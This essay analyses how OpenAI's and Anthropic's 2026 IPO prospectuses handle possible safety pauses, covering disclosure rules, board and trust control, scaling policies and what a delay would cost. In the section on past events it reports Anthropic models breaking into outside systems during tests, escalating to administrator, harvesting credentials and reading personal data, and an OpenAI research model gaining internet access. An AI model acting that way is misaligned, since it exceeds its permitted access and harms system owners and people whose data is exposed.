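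Both accounts are partly right. OpenAI gave up the financial half of the 2019 arrangement because investors demanded it. The part about safety survived and became more precise, since "mission first" now comes with a named committee and a power to stop releases. But it didn't survive because of the warning to investors. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight, and it backed down because officials with power over charities objected. An ordinary company that gave its investors the same warning would not have to satisfy such officials.

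### The confidential filing and the 2026 pauses

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential S-1. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," it wrote, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had not set a date for the listing because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". It had raised $122 billion in March, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026), so it could afford to wait.

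A company that files confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI had not published its prospectus by early December 2026, so investors could not yet compare the wording on the mission, or on a pause, with the wording in the purple box.

In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told *Fortune*, given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

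Safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In June, Dina (2026) had reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. Markets were also unsettled, and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after an early rise. Altman may have been sincere in September, but a delay already suited him in June. Whatever his motive, listing a year late usually only postpones the money.

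The training pauses are firmer evidence of what OpenAI will do. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during both pauses. Many companies would have stopped work after an incident as alarming as the one that led to the second pause, whatever they had told investors.

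OpenAI would have to describe these pauses in its prospectus if a reasonable investor would care about them, and it could hardly write only that it "may" pause training when it already had. Eleven days of idle research might cost too little to matter by itself. Investors would still want to know whether the pauses delayed any product, and they would probably care more about how the model got online. Customers' reactions could also cost OpenAI money. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down had already unnerved some startups that buy from them. The draft that OpenAI sent the SEC by June predates both pauses, so its lawyers will have to add them before the draft becomes public.

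## What Anthropic's 2026 prospectus says about slowing or stopping

Anthropic's prospectus has been public since October 26, 2026, while OpenAI's is not yet available to investors. Risk factors take up about 69,800 of the Anthropic document's 240,000 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Anthropic amended it on November 2 and November 10, and its shares began trading on November 19. Despite the warnings, the shares opened at $111.50, above the offering price of $83, and closed the first day at $97.17 (Direct Message News, 2026, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*).

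### What the founders pledged

Anthropic tells investors that "we strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, in a passage quoted by ABC News. "Strive" commits the company only to trying, and a court would almost certainly treat the sentence as puffery. Carpenter (2026), in *AI's exciting investment opportunity*, attributes an early passage headed "The Importance of Safety and Ethical Behavior" to the seven founders. In the lines he quotes, they describe how AI's rapid advance could disrupt the economy and society, but they neither promise to hold back a dangerous model nor reserve the right to do so.

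The commitments about money are much more specific. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a fund for public benefit. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Unlike Google's founders, who had promised about 1% "in some form", Anthropic named a number of shares and had already set them aside.

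Neither gift slows a model down, but the founders' pledges change who would lose money in a pause. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If a pause cut the share price by 10%, a founder who has $20 billion of shares and keeps a fifth of them would lose $400 million, and the charities due to receive the rest would lose $1.6 billion. The founder might find the pause easier to accept, or might care more about the charities' loss than their own.

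### Past events, possibilities and commitments

Anthropic's risk factors combine things that have happened with things that may happen and things the company has to do.

Some of the past events would make a cautious developer stop and think. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It told investors that these events had already happened, which Google's parent had failed to do about its data flaw in 2018.

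Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern also held inside the company, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It says its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred" (quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, Carpenter, 2026).

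In a passage that Carpenter quotes, Anthropic says it uses its models to build their successors, so a flaw in one could spread to the next. If the company can't manage such risks, its "ability to deploy" its most advanced models "could be adversely affected". This wording would cover both a release that managers chose to delay and one that they couldn't complete. But because it describes lost deployment as something that might happen to Anthropic, an investor could easily miss that the company might delay a release on purpose. Elsewhere, according to NPR, Anthropic says it may fail to "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction", so it evidently expects to restrict some.

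The commitments are fewer, and they pull in different directions:

| Disclosure | Kind | What it means for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into outside systems during tests | Past event | A possible reason to pause has already occurred |
| Capabilities may outrun safety measures | Possibility | Describes when a pause might be needed, but doesn't require one |
| Deployment of advanced models could suffer | Possibility | Warns of a cost without saying whether Anthropic would choose it |
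| Directors must balance profit, people affected and the public benefit | Legal duty | Allows a pause but will seldom compel one |
| Minimum payments for computing | Contracts | Bills continue while a model is off sale |

The last row may matter most. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and Mills reports that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. Amazon's debts put it in a similar but milder position in 2001. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a short pause wouldn't bankrupt it. But nobody has a right to demand a pause that is comparable to the suppliers' contractual right to payment.

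### How the scaling policy lost its pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The promise appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls it the only commitment in the policy that bound the company, which was then worth around $4 billion.

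Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped it and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on. *Time* reported that Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told the magazine that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

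The old promise was general, but someone could have quoted it against the company. The new promise depends on a two-part condition, which Anthropic can fail to meet simply because it has a close competitor, and in 2026 it had at least two. Anthropic's leaders also decide whether each part of the condition is met.

The promise lasted less than two and a half years, much less than Google's pledge on weapons. Anthropic dropped it eight months before the prospectus appeared, so nobody who bought shares in November can say the company changed the policy after taking their money. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic kept its promises until they became expensive. Kaplan's explanation is also plausible, since in 2023 Anthropic may have expected other developers and governments to adopt similar rules. On either account, a company can drop a promise in its own policy when it no longer wants to keep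 it.

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", a post that Kaplan held, decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether it could be released. The board had to approve any changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of Anthropic's directors. The Trust therefore had a chance to object before Anthropic dropped the pause from the policy.

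### A threshold met nine days before trading

The policy still contains thresholds, and Anthropic met one of them during the offering. That threshold concerns AI that helps with AI research enough to double the pace at which capabilities improve. People in the field call this process recursive self-improvement, because each model helps build a better one.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added a warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic told TechCrunch that its current models had not crossed the threshold but that future ones soon might (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*).

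Eight days later, in a second amendment, Anthropic said it had determined that "we have met this threshold". It based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current ones do. The day before, in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

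Given the rulings against Alphabet and Facebook, a careful lawyer would have advised the change from "may" to "have." If Anthropic had gone public on November 19 still saying it "may" meet a threshold it had already met, buyers would have had a strong claim under Section 11. So securities law probably helped get the company to speak plainly within days.

The prospectus could not force Anthropic to slow or stop. On the morning of the listing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. By early December, Anthropic had not announced a pause in training in response to the policy's threshold. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, accused Anthropic of racing toward AI that can build itself.

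### Who could order a pause

Anthropic's board runs the company, so a majority of its seven directors could halt the training, release or serving of a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven and can remove them. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The Trust's special share gives it no claim on profits and has no expiry date.

The trustees can't order a pause themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in the S-1 that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, nevertheless describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate if the Trust acts through its directors. To stop a release, the trustees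 would have to persuade the four directors they chose, or replace the ones who refused, and the release might go ahead in the meantime.

An empty board seat can weaken this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, noted on October 7 that the Trust had left one of its four seats vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the three Trust directors had wanted a pause and the other three hadn't, he would have decided. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic also had to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

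The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and new stock can't dilute it. It lets them elect the other three directors and defeat almost any shareholder proposal, but not remove the directors the Trust chose. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share expires once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, which would slow an outside takeover.

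The founders have more influence over a pause through their jobs than through this share. As chief executive, Amodei can stop a training run without asking shareholders, and the public shareholders could neither make him do so nor prevent it. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price put pressure on Zuckerberg in 2022 even though he controlled Meta's votes. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth about $232 billion by NPR's estimate, an average of roughly $44 million each. Google's engineers could threaten to resign over a principle at moderate financial cost. An Anthropic engineer now has a great deal of money tied to the share price, though one who has already sold some shares may find it easier to leave.

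The board also has a safety and risk committee. After the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, unlike Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic began as a company, not a charity, so no attorney general had the chance to demand that its committee have the same power over releases as OpenAI's.

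### Who could remove the Trust, and who could defend it

NPR reports that the founders can dissolve the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which votes only on certain limited matters.

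Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the Trust, since any one of them could save it by siding with the trustees. But the founders have worked together for years and each has billions of dollars at stake, so their decisions are far from independent.

Before the listing, loops found that the charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust, and converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock needed the Trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. Anthropic has said that the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough can enforce that agreement. It did not include customers or the public. If the trustees neglected safety, those entitled to sue them would be the company they supervise and investors who might not mind the neglect.

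The trustees have so much discretion that their backgrounds matter too. They include the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Anthropic says it intends the Trust to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That would be reasonable if the Trust's work were mostly picking competent directors, but it is a weakness if the trustees ever have to decide whether Anthropic's own researchers are wrong about a model.

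### What safety had already cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that the company will lose money over a principle. Anthropic would not agree to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

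The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the label could cost much more. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection, as Nolan reports. The company kept to its position while preparing to sell shares, when a settlement would have been most convenient, and so far it has held out better than Google did over its weapons pledge.

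The dispute, however, is about how a customer may use a model that is already on sale. Anthropic came closest to a pause in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that this was the first model Anthropic had publicly called too risky for general release, and thought the decision might pay off in the long run. It wasn't a complete halt, because selected organizations could use the model to secure their software. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. The decision had delayed some sales by about two months and may have lost others for good, but the attention was also valuable to a company about to go public.

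Three days after that launch, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. Customers lost access, as they would in a voluntary pause, but Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* warns against confusing a forced suspension with a voluntary pause. It argues that a developer that governs itself well would set the terms in advance and stop before it released a dangerous model or built the next one. The essay also rejects the idea that Anthropic never gives anything up for its principles, given what it had lost in the Pentagon dispute. It asks who would have the authority to slow the next model once the company was public, and whether anyone outside would notice if they used it.

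The suspension shows that customers, suppliers and shareholders can survive a sudden halt in service, but not whether Anthropic would impose one on itself.

### Warnings as advertising and as evidence

The State of AI, a website covering the industry, argues that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for five years, and that it set the company apart from competitors and helped it recruit. An employee named Coxon joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and resigned that September. He said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

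The same website treats a prospectus differently because the company is liable for what it tells investors. Anthropic seems to agree, warning that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. That liability makes the warnings better evidence of sincerity than a slogan. But Anthropic is mainly liable for leaving dangers out, so it risks little by listing one more, and it isn't required to act on that danger.

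Readers disagree about whether Anthropic overstated or understated the danger. Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company for years, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal business. He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. "Could pose" is mild wording, given that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

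If Mowshowitz is right about the second point, the consequences for investors may not be what Anthropic's lawyers intended. A company that understates how much it would give up for safety makes its shares easier to sell, but it has less protection when it does give something up than if it had warned investors frankly. A blunter warning would have been better for both Anthropic and its investors.

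Chakravorti complains that Anthropic counts harms only when they might cost its shareholders money. He finds one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and nothing about workers losing their skills. Direct Message News makes a similar point, that investors chose the risk for a possible gain and nobody asked everyone else. Both are correct, but a prospectus is meant to tell investors about the risks to their money. Chakravorti sensibly proposes a second document about the risks to the public. Anthropic could add this to the report it must already give its shareholders as a public benefit corporation.

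In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost and building a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

### Pacing alone or together

In September 2026, a month before the filing, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that refusing to build advanced AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, "while building it too fast is reckless". He wrote that Anthropic had looked for a middle way by trying to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially.

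The prospectus is more guarded than Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but the rest of the pacing plan would have to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic had announced on October 15 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to competitors if it doesn't manage this. So Amodei was asking the industry to slow down while his company told investors that its success depended on speeding research up. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since someone can sincerely want industry-wide limits and still keep pace with competitors without them, but it does mean that Anthropic's shareholders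 have invested in the faster plan.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a broader promise than the scaling policy does. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he said, for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure, and he did not make the promise depend on what competitors do. But he did not specify a test that a model would have to fail, so outsiders can't tell when the promise applies.

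Amodei's speech also came a day too late for the people who had bought at $83. Section 11 doesn't cover a speech made after the offering, and people who bought later would have to show under Rule 10b-5 that he didn't mean what he said. Making his boldest promise in a speech was legally safer than making it in the prospectus, as Google's and Facebook's founders did with theirs.

Anthropic's defenders can say that an unconditional promise to pause alone would be foolish. If Anthropic stopped for a year and its competitors didn't, one of them, perhaps a less careful company, would still develop the same dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. That same week, Sam Altman of OpenAI described the competition as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it called for more caution. Each company can honestly say that it would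 like to slow down but can't because of the other.

The strength of this defence depends on why Anthropic pauses. If it has built a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, withholding it protects people from that model, whatever OpenAI sells. If the worry is that the whole field is moving too fast for anyone to keep control, one company stopping achieves much less.

Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, suspects that if Anthropic pursued recursive self-improvement less eagerly, OpenAI would too. The protesters, who gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of the listing, mainly wanted the government to ban recursive self-improvement, but also called on developers to stop voluntarily. Raemon thinks some Anthropic employees expect to eventually call for a general halt and then stop work themselves, but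 believe it is too early. He disagrees, though he admits the answer isn't entirely obvious.

OpenAI has paused training twice, which weakens the claim that no developer can realistically stop alone. But both pauses were short and partial, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried a pause long enough for the other to overtake it.

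## What a pause clause in a prospectus would have to say

Anthropic's investors can read much more about what might go wrong with its models than about what the company would do in response. Before each release, according to Sharma, a team looks for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic warns that the results may lead it to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A full pause clause, meaning prospectus language about when and how a company may pause and what this could cost, would also state which results lead to a delay, who decides, and how much revenue is at stake.

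### What the disclosure rules require

Two SEC rules cover most of what an AI developer's prospectus must disclose about a possible pause. Item 105 requires the developer to describe each material risk under its own heading. The SEC rewrote that rule in 2020 to make risk factors "more tailored to the particular facts and circumstances of each registrant", as quoted in the National Law Review. An AI developer that warns only that technology companies sometimes launch products late doesn't meet that standard.

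Item 303 governs management's discussion of the financial results. Pillsbury's *Amendments to Reg S-K Items Annexes* explains that a company must discuss known events that are reasonably likely to change the relationship between its costs and revenues. A release delay is such an event, because sales slow while computing bills continue. The company must also discuss known commitments and uncertainties that are likely to affect its cash, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*.

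"Reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not", so a developer that delayed two of its last six models because of test results should probably discuss the possibility of another delay as a known uncertainty. A developer that has never delayed a model could mention the possibility only in its risk factors.

Both rules concern only disclosure. A developer could comply by truthfully writing that its chief executive decides case by case and may release a model that fails every test. That would warn investors that the company probably won't pause. Sharma argues that to make a pause credible, a company has to give someone the authority to stop a launch, set aside enough money to survive the delay, and decide in advance what happens to managers who bypass the rules.

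### A pause that begins after the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on November 18, 2026. A later pause for a new reason wouldn't make the prospectus false, so investors would care mostly about how soon they found out.

Investors could wait months to learn of a safety pause, because American securities law doesn't require a listed company to announce every important event at once. The company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as signing a major contract or replacing the chief executive, but a safety pause isn't one of them. If the pause is material, it belongs in the next regular report. In its quarterly report, the 10-Q, the company must disclose material changes in its risk factors, according to Lexis Practice Advisor, and Item 303 requires it to discuss material changes in its results.

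The wait for the next regular report is longest when a pause begins just after the company files its third-quarter report. Anthropic listed as a non-accelerated filer, the category with the longest deadlines. If a company in that category with a December year-end filed its third-quarter report in mid-November and stopped releasing models the next day, its next regular report would be the annual one, due at the end of March, about four and a half months later. The SEC has proposed half-yearly reports, which Cahill says met considerable opposition. Under that proposal, if the half-year report were due 45 days after the end of June, a pause that began in mid-August could go unreported until the end of March.

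The news would usually come out sooner. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires companies to promptly disclose any information likely to affect their share price, although shareholders generally can't sue to enforce that rule. A company that has cancelled a spring launch can't keep telling investors to expect it. Employees who know about a material pause also can't lawfully trade until the public knows, which would be awkward at Anthropic, where employees own so much stock.

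Customers would notice within minutes if a developer stopped serving its main model. A halt in training could last for months without affecting sales, and outsiders would probably learn of it only from the company or a leak.

### The terms investors need

A clause should specify whether the company may stop training, releasing or serving a model, because the costs differ so much. The three measures in Anthropic's filing all apply to models that already exist. Staff can still use a model while its release is delayed, and Anthropic uses its models to build their successors. A clause that covered only releases would therefore do little to slow the development of new models.

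The trigger is harder to write. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company built its first policy on "if-then" commitments, under which a model that passed a certain level of capability, for example in biological science, needed stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the commitment to pause that came with those requirements. One of the people who developed the idea in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that couldn't safely train its next model without certain protections would hurry to build them, so the rule could be useful even if the company never had to pause.

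A pause clause works only if people outside management can tell when the company has reached the trigger. Managers would find it harder to dispute whether a model broke into three of ten test networks than whether a risk is "unacceptable".

Investors also need to know who decides whether to pause and who can override that decision. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. They need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other developers already create. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that the chief executive can't release a model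 and explain the decision only afterward.

A company can't honestly promise how long a pause will last, because it doesn't know how long the repair will take. If a clause ended every pause after 90 days, work might resume while the model was still just as dangerous. But the company can tell investors how often it will review the decision and what must change before work resumes.

The clause should also list past pauses, with their dates, reasons and estimated costs. Anthropic would list the two months it kept Claude Mythos from general release. It would list the government's June 2026 suspension separately, since that is not evidence of the company's willingness to stop.

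The clause should also identify the bills that would continue during a pause. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment. Investors would want to know which payments Anthropic could postpone.

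Investors also need to know whether the developer would pause even in a close race with competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, about five months after version 3.0. A prospectus that refers to "our safety policy" could be out of date before the first annual report. The clause should identify the version by date and commit the company to announcing any weaker version before adopting it. The company could announce it in an 8-K, which it may file even when not required to.

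### Three ways to write the clause

Suppose an AI developer delayed one model for four months in 2026, lost an estimated $300 million in sales, and is now holding back another. It could write a vague clause:

> We are committed to developing AI safely and responsibly. We may delay or limit our products when we believe this serves our mission, which could harm our results.

It could warn investors fairly:

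> We may stop training a model, delay its release or stop serving it if our tests show that it could cause serious harm. In 2026 we delayed one model for four months, which we estimate cost us $300 million in revenue, and we are delaying another now. A 90-day delay in releasing new models could reduce a quarter's revenue by 5% to 30%, and we would still have to pay for computing. Our chief executive decides when to pause and when to resume, and may decide against a pause because competitors are releasing similar models. We can change this policy without shareholders' consent and will announce any change before it takes effect.

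Or it could commit itself:

> We will not release a model until it has passed the tests listed in our charter and an outside evaluator has confirmed the results. Only our safety committee can make an exception, by unanimous vote, and we will publish its reasons before the release. These rules apply whatever our competitors do. Shareholders and our trustees must both approve any change to them.

The clauses differ on the legal tests and on whether they constrain the company:

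| | Vague clause | Fair warning | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puffery | First sentence, almost certainly | No, evidence could disprove the dates and figures | No, it names tests and a procedure |
| A past event presented as a mere possibility | Yes | No | No, but it omits the past delay and its cost |
| Constrains the developer | No | Slightly | Yes, if the charter contains the same rules |

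The vague clause would be risky in California's federal courts for the same reason as Facebook's warning about misused data.

The fair warning leaves the chief executive free to do almost anything, since its only firm promise is to announce changes. But shareholders who buy after reading it can't reasonably complain about a pause, so the chief executive can't easily blame them if the company doesn't pause.

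In the commitment, "until it has passed" is safer wording than "if it fails", because a developer that skips a test can't fail it. Investors can't learn from the commitment what a pause might cost, so the developer would need to print the fair warning beside it. The commitment also doesn't restrict training or internal use. A sentence in a prospectus doesn't bind future directors, so the commitment would get most of its force from the charter.

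### What a 90-day delay might cost Anthropic

Anthropic's finance staff could estimate the effect of a release delay much better than an outsider can, but even a rough calculation is more useful to investors than "could adversely affect our results". Suppose Anthropic postpones its new models for 90 days and keeps selling its existing ones. The lost revenue is roughly R × s × d × c, where R is a quarter's revenue, s is the share of revenue that normally comes from models less than six months old, d is the fraction of that share the delayed models would have earned, and c is the fraction of those sales that customers don't replace by using older models.

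| | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, quarterly revenue | $17.0 billion | $24.9 billion | Third-quarter revenue; the high case assumes another 47% growth |
| s, share from models under six months old | 40% | 80% | Assumption |
| d, part of that from the delayed models | 50% | 50% | Assumes one major release a quarter, with the newest two earning equal amounts |
| c, part that customers don't replace | 25% | 75% | Assumption |
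| Revenue lost | $0.85 billion | $7.5 billion | 5% and 30% of the quarter |
| Monthly computing payments | $3.7 billion | $7.6 billion | Estimates explained below |
| Cash before the delay | $249 billion | $249 billion | Cash on hand plus money from the offering |

The low estimate for computing spreads the $895.4 billion evenly over 20 years, because Rijo describes the commitments as covering the next two decades. The high estimate starts from Anthropic's third-quarter operating costs of $17.5 billion and subtracts $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It treats everything left as computing, which is certainly too much, and assumes the bills grow by 47% along with revenue.

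Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash before the listing. Anthropic (2026) then sold shares at $83 each, including those covered by the underwriters' option to buy extra shares. The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering before expenses and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

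Anthropic would owe the computing payments with or without a delay, so adding them to the lost revenue would overstate the delay's cost. They matter because the company would have to keep making them while sales were lower. Three months of payments would come to $11 billion in the low case and $23 billion in the high case. The lost revenue would be at most about 3% of Anthropic's cash, so the delay would not threaten the company's survival, but it would clearly affect the accounts. With the low-case revenue loss and no savings, the third-quarter operating loss would have been about $1.4 billion instead of $567 million.

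The true cost could be lower, because some customers would buy the new model later and Anthropic could rent less computing at short notice, on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. It could be much higher if large customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. Pausing service would be far worse than either case, because Anthropic would lose all revenue from the models it withdrew. Its cash would still cover more than two years of computing at the high-case rate, but its total commitments are more than three times its cash, and the annual bills may rise steeply.

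### Reasons a company might refuse

If a company keeps writing "we will" after its directors have stopped meaning it, shareholders have grounds to sue that they wouldn't have if its promises were vaguer. These suits also protect the public poorly. Shareholders usually sue after the share price has fallen, perhaps because a model has already caused harm, and the company pays them rather than the victims. Strict promises can also have bad results, since a faulty test might delay a harmless model for months. The model commitment therefore allows exceptions if the company publishes its reasons first.

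Directors may also fear that a frank clause would lower the share price. If one had reduced Anthropic's offering price by 1%, the company would have received about $1.2 billion less from the public and private sales together. That is a real cost, but if the facts would have led buyers to pay less, then buyers who weren't told them paid too much.

The discount also ought to be small. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at the offering price at $1.5 trillion. Even if the entire $7.5 billion in the high case were lost profit, it would equal 0.5% of that value. If the shares fell by 10%, investors would be reacting to something other than the lost profit, such as the chance that a competitor would take the lead during the pause or that the danger was worse than they had thought. That fall of $150 billion would be 20 times the lost revenue,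 so the directors would probably feel more pressure from the share price than from the lost revenue.

If the clause named the test that would stop a release, competitors could guess from a pause what the model was capable of and offer the developer's customers a discount while the pause lasted. The developer could instead publish the kind of danger that would trigger a pause and the consequence, and keep the details of the test confidential. Publishing the rule might also persuade a competitor to adopt a similar one. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe the other as a reason not to slow down alone, and each might find it easier to wait if it could check what the other had promised to do.

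Lawyers will still prefer vague language, and their strongest reason is that the statutory safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover IPOs. When the SEC last revised Item 303, someone asked it to extend the safe harbour to IPO forecasts for one kind of disclosure. The SEC replied that wider protection was beyond the scope of the revision (Federal Register, *Management’s Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information*, 2021). But the same release confirms that Rule 175 applies to forecasts in management's discussion of results. A developer could therefore put its estimate for a 90-day delay there, with its assumptions, if it had a reasonable basis for the figures.

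Vagueness has legal risks of its own when employees have been more candid in public. The State of AI, a website, argued that if Anthropic underplayed the danger in its filing, it would contradict Hubinger, a serving research leader who had spoken under his own name. It suggested that this might cause the company more trouble than an alarming risk factor would.

### Charter terms, trustees and cash

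A developer could better protect a pause by changing who has power over a release and how a delay affects the developer's finances. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argued in June 2026 that the authority to pause could rest with Anthropic's scaling policy, its customers or the partners financing its computing, among others, but that none of them was set up to hold it.

A charter term could forbid the release of any model that had not passed named tests, and could itself be changed only with the consent of the trustees and a large majority of shareholders. The tests would then be hard to update, and those written in 2026 may be useless for the models of 2029. The charter could instead fix the procedure and let the safety committee update the tests, as long as the trustees approved any weaker ones.

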